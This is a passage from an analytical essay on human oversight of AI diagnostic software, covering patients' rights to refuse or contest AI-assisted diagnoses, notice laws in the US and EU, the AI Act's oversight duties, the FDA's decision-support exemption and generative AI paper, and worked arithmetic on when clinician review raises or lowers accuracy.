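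He also objects that hospitals would have to maintain two systems, using money that could have gone to other patients. The cost depends on the software, and the MASAI trial of breast screening allows a rough estimate. Radiologists made about 2.07 readings per woman in standard screening and 1.15 with AI support. If 5,000 of 50,000 women refused the software, the programme would need about 4,600 extra readings. At 50 readings an hour, that is some 92 hours of a radiologist's time, or little more than a minute per refusal. The programme should tell women who refuse that standard reading detected fewer of the cancers in the trial.

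Refusals are easy to accommodate in this case because Sweden still has enough radiologists who can read images without the software. If a programme lets their number fall, refusals will become harder to honour, and eventually impossible. Hospitals also need these radiologists to catch the software's errors and to take over when it fails. A hospital that keeps them for those reasons can honour some refusals with little extra effort, and the refusals give the radiologists practice in reading without the software.

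Some patients may have no human alternative to automated diagnosis. A primary care clinic may have bought an autonomous retinal test because the nearest eye specialist has a six-month waiting list. A patient with diabetes can refuse the test, but she may then go without screening. Her consent to the test may still be valid, as consent to a drug is when no other drug exists for the disease. But the clinic should not tell her that she has a free choice between a machine and a doctor.

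Temsah and colleagues distinguish two things a patient may mean by "don't use a language model on me". She may want to prevent something, such as the transfer of her records to an outside company, or she may want the hospital to provide something, such as a physician with time to do the same work unaided. They think the first claim is usually stronger, because the hospital can often meet it by leaving a program switched off. Meeting the second takes staff and money that other patients also need, and hospitals have no unlimited duty to do so.

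One recommended approach is for the clinician to find out what worries the patient, say which uses of the software she can avoid, explain what she might lose, and write down what they agree. A patient who refuses should still get the best care the clinic can offer without the software. These steps are harder when the software is built into the record system, because the clinician may not know everywhere it is running.

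### Contesting a diagnosis

A patient who accepts the software may still want to challenge its result. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), Ploug and Holm propose that patients should be able to contest the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and the division of labour between it and the health professionals. To do this, a patient needs information about each. For example, she could ask whether the software had her current list of medicines, how often it misses disease in women of her age, and whether anyone looked at the scan before seeing the output.

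A right to contest creates much less work for the hospital than a right to refuse, because the hospital does extra work only for patients who object, and those patients may have a reason to. Someone whose symptoms persist after a clear scan has evidence that neither the software nor the radiologist had. The right to contest also gives a purpose to telling patients that software was used, since they cannot contest its part in their diagnosis without knowing about it.

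The second reviewer must examine the scan afresh. If she opens it with the software's "normal" on the screen, she may search less carefully, as the mammogram readers did. She should see the patient's objection first and the software's output last. The right to a second look will also favour patients who are educated, confident and fluent in the clinic's language. A hospital that relies on complaints will find fewer errors in other patients' diagnoses, so patients' challenges can supplement its audits but not replace them.

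### What the law gives patients

Legislatures have begun to require notice to patients where courts have not. A legislature doesn't have to show that notice would change a reasonable patient's decision, since voters may want to know regardless. The main rules differ in when they require notice.

| Law | When it applies | What the patient gets |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (in force since January 2025) | Generative AI produces a message about a patient's clinical information, and no licensed provider reviews it | A statement that AI generated it, and instructions for reaching a person |
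| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on the patient's record | Notice of that use |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (January 2026) | A provider uses AI in relation to a health service or treatment | Notice by the first day of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) (August 2026) | A person interacts directly with an AI system | Notice, unless it is obvious |
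| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects a person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing | Protection from such decisions, with exceptions |

California's AB 3030 lets a clinician's review replace notice to the patient, while Texas's SB 1188 requires both. In California, a message drafted by a language model needs no notice if a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. This makes sense if the review is careful, but a clinic can also avoid the notice by having a nurse approve drafts quickly, which leaves the patient with no warning and not much protection. In Texas, practitioners must review the records that AI creates and tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. A Texan whose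 radiologist uses software to look for lung clots should therefore hear about it, whereas AB 3030 doesn't cover such software unless it generates messages to patients.

The later Texas act is worded more broadly, but the notice it describes tells people that they are interacting with an AI system, which fits a chatbot better than a program that reads scans in the background. None of the three American laws gives patients a right to refuse the software or to have a human decide.

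Italy has gone further than the EU in requiring that patients be told about AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal and ethical issues, Article 7 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. The review favors disclosure in proportion to materiality, without a signed form for every background algorithm.

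Article 86 of the AI Act gives patients a right to an explanation of software's part in a decision about them only if that use is on one of the act's lists. The list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Most software that reads scans falls outside the article because it counts as high-risk as a medical device rather than through that list. The woman with sepsis could therefore ask a European hospital to explain the part its triage score played, but the woman with the missed lung cancer probably could not ask for an explanation.

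Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to giving patients a right to a human decision. It has exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts and for decisions authorized by law, with tighter conditions for health data. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the patient can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome. An autonomous diagnostic system could plausibly fall under the article, but a physician's involvement takes the decision outside it, because the decision is no longer based "solely" on software.

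In a 2023 case about a German company that sold credit scores to banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. If courts applied the same reasoning to medicine, a hospital could not avoid Article 22 by having a physician approve every output in a few seconds. A patient who wanted to use the right under Article 22 would then need evidence of how the physician had reviewed her case, which only the hospital's records could provide.

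## What regulators and professional bodies require

Patients can contest a diagnosis only once they suspect that something is wrong with it, but regulators can demand proper review in advance. The EU's AI Act requires software makers and hospitals to provide for human oversight, although this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices. American law instead treats review by a clinician as a reason for less regulation. If the clinician can check the basis of the software's advice, the maker may be able to sell the product without going through the FDA.

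### What the AI Act asks of software makers

The AI Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. In medicine the deployer is usually a hospital, though a doctor who runs her own practice can be one too. Article 14 is mainly about the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the software or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the system must enable the people who oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

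- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies. A radiologist should know, for example, that a program tends to miss small clots in the outer arteries of the lung.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly. A cardiologist who receives a score of 0.82 needs to know whether it is a probability.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
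- Stop the system safely. If the software sorts scans by urgency, stopping it safely might mean returning to the order in which the scans arrived.

Article 13 supplies much of the knowledge that the first and third of these require. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", its performance in specific groups of people. A vendor that knew its sepsis score underestimated risk in people on beta-blockers would therefore have to tell the hospital. The instructions must also be concise and comprehensible, which should make it harder to hide such a warning in a long manual.

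The requirement on automation bias is much weaker because it concerns only awareness of the bias, and the results from the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest that people can be aware of the bias without resisting it. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough. A regulator could reply that reviewers who miss most of the software's errors are not overseeing it "effectively", but Article 14 sets no minimum correction rate and does not mention measuring one.

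The Act is stricter about identifying people from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The system's logs must also identify those two people. Diagnostic software must keep automatic logs too, but the Act does not require them to show which clinician reviewed an output or for how long. As a result, a patient who suspects that her physician approved a diagnosis in three seconds may be unable to confirm it from the logs.

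### What the AI Act asks of hospitals

Under Article 26, a hospital must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). To the extent that the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative.

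This would help the junior doctor who sees a fracture the software missed but is not allowed to depart from its report. If the hospital has made her the overseer, it has given the job to someone without the necessary authority. It could comply by letting her correct the report or by making sure a consultant is always available.

The case of the radiologist who has 15 seconds per scan is less clear. She has the competence, training and authority, so it depends on whether "necessary support" includes enough time. It should, because she cannot use the other three without it. Neither article mentions time, although van de Sande and colleagues made it one of their four conditions for oversight. Hospitals are most likely to cut time when they buy software to save money, so regulators should say explicitly that time counts as support.

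The two articles also leave out the conflict of interest that Sterz and colleagues describe, in which the person overseeing the software also uses it to get through her own work. A hospital could comply with Article 26 and still reward its radiologists only for speed.

### The delay to 2028

Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to high-risk AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The law firm Cooley explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed this date from 2 August 2027. For systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, the new date is 2 December 2027. The rules were delayed mainly because the technical standards companies need to demonstrate compliance were not ready.

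A company that lawfully sells a model of its software before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. This gives vendors a reason to launch products early and then avoid redesigning them, even where a redesign would make oversight easier.

The same regulation also relaxed an existing duty. Since February 2025, the AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now the Commission and national governments must help them develop that knowledge. Until August 2028, the Act therefore puts less pressure on hospitals to train their reviewers than it did before.

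Device makers had wanted a larger change. Most diagnostic software is high-risk under the Act because European device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, says industry associations lobbied for the AI requirements to apply through device law alone. According to Medical Device Network, the European Parliament backed the idea by a large majority on 26 March 2026. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, acknowledges that the Council's position prevailed.

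The final text of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where medical device law already gives patients equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. It can relax the design rules for human oversight in Article 14 but not the duties in Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers.

A separate proposal from December 2025 could remove that protection. *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026) explains that it would move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly, and the Commission would then have to write equivalent requirements into device law. Article 26 would no longer apply directly either. Because device law is mostly about manufacturers, the new rules could reproduce their duties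 but omit those of hospitals.

The proposal is not law. The Council's presidency reported on the negotiations on 5 June 2026. According to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*, governments supported the proposal but needed to do more work before they could agree on a position. They then passed the file to Ireland, which was about to take over the presidency and, according to Paquiry's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*, promised to move quickly.

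### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, the main question is whether a product counts as a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current guidance, lists the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

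1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

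The fourth criterion depends on oversight. The FDA recommends that the maker tell clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it needs, how the developers built and tested it, and how it performed. The output should also note anything unusual about the individual case, such as a missing test result. Clinicians need roughly this information to oversee an opaque algorithm, and the FDA does not ask that they be able to follow the computation.

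The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* describes the new version as more permissive than the 2022 version. Software that offers a specific diagnosis instead of a list of options still fails the third criterion for exemption from the device rules. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce those rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

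The evidence for the old preference for lists is poor, although a list does remind the clinician that there are alternatives. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came at the top of a ranked list than when it came as a single answer. The weakness of the new policy is that the clinician cannot tell from the screen whether the software presents one diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable or because it has wrongly ruled them out.

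The other change concerns urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved its limit on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth. The practical effect is small because such software still counts as a device. But the limit makes more sense under the fourth criterion, since a clinician with a minute to act probably cannot review the basis of a recommendation, however well the maker explains it.

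Covington also points out that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". In the FDA's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours is a device, whereas the agency does not intend to enforce the rules against software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. The examples don't show how the FDA would treat software that predicts what will happen in the next two weeks, so its developers have to guess.

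### One product under the four criteria

Suppose a company sells a language model to family physicians. One physician's patient has been coughing for eight weeks and has lost weight. The software reads the physician's notes, the patient's temperature, blood pressure and blood results, and a radiologist's written report on his chest X-ray. It lists lung cancer, tuberculosis and chronic bronchitis as possible diagnoses and gives reasons for each.

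The software meets the first criterion because it reads the radiologist's report and not the X-ray. A single blood pressure reading from a visit is also not a "pattern", although hourly readings of a patient's oxygen level would be. The software meets the second criterion because the notes and test results count as medical information, and the third because it offers a physician several options.

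Whether it meets the fourth depends on what the company discloses. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The physician has enough time and training to review its advice, but the program is still a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the makeup of the test data or the variables that most influenced the recommendation. Our company would have to supply all three, and may struggle with the last because the reasons a language model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. The FDA also expects recommendations to draw on well-understood and accepted sources, which is hard to show for a model trained on a large mix of text. The company would have a better case if the software linked each claim to a guideline or test result that the physician could open.

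Small changes to the product would alter its legal status:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| It names only lung cancer because the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| It reads the chest X-ray itself | Device: fails criterion 1 |
| It sounds an alarm when a patient may have sepsis | Device: fails criteria 3 and 4 |
| It sends the list to the patient | Device: fails criterion 3 |
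| It does not reveal which parts of the record it used | Device: fails criterion 4 |

The second row explains why radiology dominates the FDA's list of authorised AI devices. Software that reads images cannot qualify for this exemption, however carefully a radiologist checks its output, but a language model that performs the broader task of suggesting a diagnosis may qualify.

### A review that may not happen

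The fourth criterion requires that a clinician be able to check the software's recommendations, but she may not actually check them. If a company discloses enough about its software for a physician to do so, it can sell the product without showing the FDA how often the recommendations are wrong or how often physicians notice.

The FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, and treats urgency as dangerous because a hurried clinician cannot consider other information. But clinicians also follow wrong advice when they have time to check it. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts followed the software's wrong advice as often without a countdown as with one. Excluding urgent software from the exemption is sensible, but it does not justify assuming that clinicians review the advice of all other software.

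Congress made the exemption because physicians have always used textbooks, guidelines and scores such as CURB-65 without FDA approval, and reviewing every simple score calculator would be wasteful. That argument is convincing when a clinician can check the software's work faster than she could do it herself. It is much weaker for a language model's differential diagnosis, which is far harder to check.

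Regulators would do better to require more evidence of review when software is harder to check. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability tests to determine whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Makers of simple calculators would not need such a test, but for software that writes diagnoses, the test could include planted errors, and the labeling could report how often clinicians corrected them.

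The exemption also does not give the clinician any time or authority. The guidance covers products, so unlike Article 26, it does not require hospitals to appoint competent reviewers. According to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, a bill in the US Senate would protect health workers from retaliation at work when they override decision support or report that it is unsafe. That would strengthen the authority condition, but clinicians may still have only 15 seconds to review each scan.

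### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

Language models that fall outside the exemption are a problem for the FDA because nobody can test every question a user might ask them. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which proposes judging each function's risk on two axes. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the first as a range from software that only provides information to software that acts by itself. The second is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output.

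A program that summarizes a patient's sleep diary would be low on both axes, while one that adjusts an insulin dose without human approval would be high on both. The FDA would treat a risk score differently from a strongly worded instruction, and software under continuous supervision by a clinician differently from software that acts on its own.

Regulators should lower their risk estimate for supervised software only by as much as supervision reduces the errors that reach patients. If readers correct as few errors as the inexperienced radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment did, they miss about four-fifths of the software's errors, and regulators would be wrong to treat the supervised product as much safer. The FDA could require manufacturers to report how often readers correct the software's errors before it lowers the risk estimate.

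To evaluate these products, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach that resembles the way physicians qualify. MedTech Dive mentions exams, supervision and public reporting as the inspiration. The evaluation would have two stages:

- Benchmarking would test the software's clinical knowledge, safety, communication and ability to handle unfamiliar cases, without involving patients.
- Clinical confirmation would test whether it works in real or realistic conditions. Depending on the risk, the evidence could range from old patient records to a randomized trial.

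The comparison with physicians has limits. An examiner can infer a lot from a young doctor's answers, because people who can diagnose a rare heart disease can nearly always recognize a common cold. A language model's abilities may be less even. MIRA, for example, was much better at diagnosing appendicitis than pneumonia. Physicians who pass their exams also spend years working under supervision, where colleagues learn their weaknesses. With software, monitoring after release would have to reveal those weaknesses.

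The choice of clinical evidence also determines what the FDA can learn about oversight. In a "shadow deployment", the software runs on real patients' data without affecting their care, which is a safe way to measure how often it is wrong. But if clinicians do not see its output, the test cannot show how many of its errors they would correct. If a product's safety depends on a clinician, the FDA should at some point require a study in which clinicians use it.

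The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the agency's discussion paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. The paper also does not address whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper does not settle which generative products are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance several years later.

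### What has followed the paper

Comments on the FDA's framework for generative AI medical devices closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a society of regulatory professionals, reports more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the framework's two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to put clinician oversight and practical feasibility at the center of the rules. It also warns that badly calibrated rules could delay useful products.

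Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, on the grounds that the companies are best placed to evaluate them. This is reasonable for the error rate, which a physician cannot measure from her own patients. It is less convincing for the correction rate, which also depends on how much time the hospital gives her. Developers can't control that time, but they can report how much time their own tests allowed.

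Some lawyers have a more basic objection. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, they doubt that the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, and a program that diagnoses patients by itself resembles both. (Proposals to license such software like a practitioner are part of the dispute over whether it needs a clinician at all.)

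Congress may act before the FDA does. On 29 October 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy, a physician who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would divide responsibility for health AI between the FDA and the federal office for health information technology, with closer scrutiny for riskier tools. It would also require a public meeting on how to share liability among developers, hospitals, clinicians and others, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of 2026, so the draft will need another sponsor.

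On the same day, the American Medical Association published a brief on liability. Mintz summarizes the association's main concern as physicians being blamed even when they could not adequately oversee or override an AI system. The public meeting on the draft might lead to a fairer division of blame, but patients would gain more from a rule that made adequate oversight possible.

### The WHO, the World Medical Association and the UK regulator

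International and professional bodies agree that people should stay in control of medical decisions, but they differ on where people should exercise that control. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls for oversight throughout a system's life. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI for health, which does not bind governments, calls for humans to remain in full control of medical decisions and for "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system and people supervise it at set points during development and use. This goes beyond having a clinician approve each diagnosis, and it could catch errors that are invisible in a single case.

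The WHO went further in its guidance on large multimodal models, which include language models that can read images. The guidance, first published in January 2024, warns that clinicians may overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed, and recommends that independent auditors examine models in large-scale use and publish results by age, race and disability. Such an audit would help patients from a small group more than another instruction to clinicians to be careful. But audits need money and data, which are scarcest in the countries where Abulibdeh and colleagues consider individual oversight structurally unrealistic.

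The World Medical Association, which represents national associations of physicians, revised its statement on artificial and augmented intelligence in October 2025. The statement endorses a "physician in the loop" who keeps the final say over diagnosis and treatment. This gives patients a doctor to ask about their care and protects the doctor's authority to override the system. The principle is hard to reconcile with products such as LumineticsCore, which clinics buy because no eye specialist is available. It also provides no way to tell a careful review from a quick signature, so a hospital could comply and still give its physicians too little time to assess each case.

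The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), concentrates on the product and the evidence for it. Britain has no counterpart to Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act and regulates diagnostic software under its general medical device law. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care. The commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, is one of the researchers on the trial of AI Consult in Kenya.

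The MHRA's most useful contribution to oversight is one of the ten principles for good machine learning practice that it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Under this principle, when a human is in the loop, developers should focus on how the human and the software perform together, not only on the model in isolation. To follow it, a developer would have to measure what clinicians do with wrong outputs as well as right ones. Neither the five abilities in Article 14 nor the four American criteria require that measurement. However, the principle is not binding, and in the United States it applies to medical devices, so the maker of an exempt language model has no regulatory reason to follow it.

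## Should oversight remain when the algorithm is more accurate?

If developers followed the MHRA's principle and measured how clinicians and software perform together, some would find that the software does better alone. A clinician who changes correct diagnoses as well as wrong ones can make the final results less accurate than the algorithm's. In that case, a rule requiring the clinician's approval would harm the patients legislators wanted to protect.

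### The case for autonomous AI

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, made this argument in August 2026 with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, disputes a prediction by Robert Wachter, also a physician. Wachter expects the best care to come from doctors who use AI, and thinks AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". The argument against him runs as follows:

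1. AI already matches or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than people alone, people who correct it make its results worse.
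4. So once AI is clearly better at a task, requiring a clinician to oversee each case will harm patients.

Emanuel and his co-authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Much of their evidence, like the MAI-DxO results, comes from written or simulated cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes one example, in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed.

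Three of the four authors have a financial interest in the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health care companies. These interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong. The American Medical Association (AMA), which opposes autonomous AI, also has an interest because it represents the physicians whose work is at stake.

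### When review lowers accuracy

The claim that correction makes better software worse is true only under a condition. Let a be the share of cases the algorithm gets right. The clinician corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers, so her review adds accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × w.

Suppose an algorithm is right in 95% of cases, and the clinician reviewing its diagnoses corrects 40% of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. She then corrects errors in 2.0% of all cases and introduces them in 2.85%, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. Small changes in any of the three assumed rates can reverse the result.

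| Algorithm right (a) | Correction rate (c) | False-override rate (w) | Cases corrected | Cases spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 3% | 2.0% | 2.85% | 94.15% |
| 95% | 40% | 2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 95.1% |
| 95% | 60% | 3% | 3.0% | 2.85% | 95.15% |
| 90% | 40% | 3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 91.3% |
| 99% | 40% | 3% | 0.4% | 2.97% | 96.43% |

Suppose clinicians correct a share c of the software's errors and change a share w of its right answers to wrong ones. Their review improves accuracy as long as c/w is greater than the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. The ratio of right to wrong outputs is 19 for software that is right 95% of the time and 99 for software that is right 99% of the time. In an interview reported in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel uses the example of software that is right 99.9% of the time and says that a doctor's change is more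 likely to be a mistake as AI gets better. At 99.9%, a clinician who corrects 40% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than 4 in every 10,000 right answers for review to help.

Few clinicians could do that if they kept overriding as often as before. But as people learn that software is seldom wrong, both w and c tend to fall. Whether their ratio rises or falls is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between chest scans and skin lesions.

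The condition does not include the clinician's accuracy. A clinician who is less accurate than the software overall can still improve its results if she makes different mistakes and overrides it only when she has good evidence. In the earlier worked example, the algorithm had higher sensitivity and specificity than the clinician, yet she was right in 81% of the cases where it flagged a disease and she disagreed. Emanuel and his co-authors therefore need evidence about what reviewers do, because they cannot derive their claim from the software's greater accuracy.

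### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

A clinician who lowers accuracy by reviewing every case may raise it by reviewing only the cases where the algorithm is unsure. Suppose the algorithm is still right in 95% of cases overall, but reports high confidence in four-fifths of them and is right in 99% of those. It must then be right in 79% of the rest. If the clinician reviews only that doubtful fifth, with the same c and w as before, she corrects a wrong diagnosis in 1.68% of all cases and replaces a right one with a wrong one in 0.47%. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96.2%, whereas it fell to 94.15% when she reviewed everything.

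According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School has proposed that AI read the cases in which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, with AI assistance only when they are unsure. His group found that AI helped clinicians most when they were uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice worsened their performance.

The arrangement depends on calibration, meaning that the software must report lower confidence when it is more likely to be wrong. The arrangement also leaves some errors that no clinician will see. In the example, 80 of every 10,000 patients get a confident wrong answer, and a hospital that adopts the workflow has to find those errors by audit.

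### Which errors matter most

An error count gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a needless blood test. In 10,000 patients, the reviewer in the first example prevents 200 errors and causes 285. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed disease does ten.

Suppose a missed disease counts as 10 units of harm and any other error as 1. If the clinician overrides mainly out of caution, 60 of the 200 errors she prevents might be missed diseases, compared with 20 of the 285 she causes. She then prevents 740 units of harm and causes 465, so patients are better off with her review even though the software alone is more often right. If she mainly dismisses flags, missed diseases might instead make up 20 of the errors she prevents and 60 of those she causes. She would then prevent 380 units of harm and cause 825.

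A hospital could keep everyone involved in the decision but treat the two kinds of override differently. A clinician could order a test that the software did not suggest, but would be asked to get a second opinion before dismissing a dangerous finding. Emanuel's argument about the 99.9% system leaves out the harm that errors cause, and most of the studies that support it score answers as right or wrong.

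### What studies of human-AI teams found

A 2024 study by Ethan Goh and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open* first made many physicians consider the problem. The researchers gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. The median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who could use it had access to better answers than the ones they gave. However, the researchers had written a careful prompt for the model, while the physicians had not been trained to use it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced generative system.

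Also in 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. They measured differences in standard deviations, which allows comparison across tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes their finding that the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

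Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing. But only 171 of the results in the newer one include AI working alone, and they vary widely, so the average does not reliably predict results at any particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI divided the work, as they would under Rajpurkar's proposal. They treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis, because those studies may have differed in other ways.

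*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes all 74 studies in Vaccaro's 2024 analysis and attributes the poor average result to experimental designs that gave participants little chance to learn. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, but clinicians in hospitals may also get little chance to learn, because a radiologist who dismisses a flag may never find out whether she was right.

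The most relevant evidence for medicine is a 2025 analysis of 52 studies of clinicians and AI by Liu and colleagues in *npj Artificial Intelligence*. Clinicians who used AI did seven percentage points better than those who did not, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, but fewer than half of the clinician-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

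Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a finding, quoted in Medical Economics, that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform medical AI alone. This finding is too weak to support their argument. If a clinician's review leaves accuracy unchanged, it wastes time but does not endanger anyone, and the patient still has a person who can answer for the diagnosis. The claim that review makes care worse rests mainly on Vaccaro's average for tasks where AI outperformed humans, and most of the experiments included in that average were not medical.

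Teams may also fail because of how clinicians use the software. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomized study of written consultations, physicians with an AI assistant performed below the best models alone. When they used the assistant, they exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their answers. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' answers or the assistant alone. The physicians therefore had knowledge that the software lacked, and a better workflow might have used it.

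### Simulated patients and real ones

Southwick reports that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, objected that the studies behind the *JAMA* essay did not reflect real-world medicine and that its claim "remains unproven". Emanuel and his co-authors concede that few of the studies took place in real clinics. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors when somebody has already selected the relevant facts, but he doubts that it can get those facts from patients, who usually don't know which parts of their story matter.

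Wachter cites an Oxford study in which lay people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario got much worse diagnoses than the chatbot gave when it received the full written case. In a response that Wachter (2026) published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. One participant changed "the worst headache of their life" to a "bad headache", which a real sufferer would be unlikely to do.

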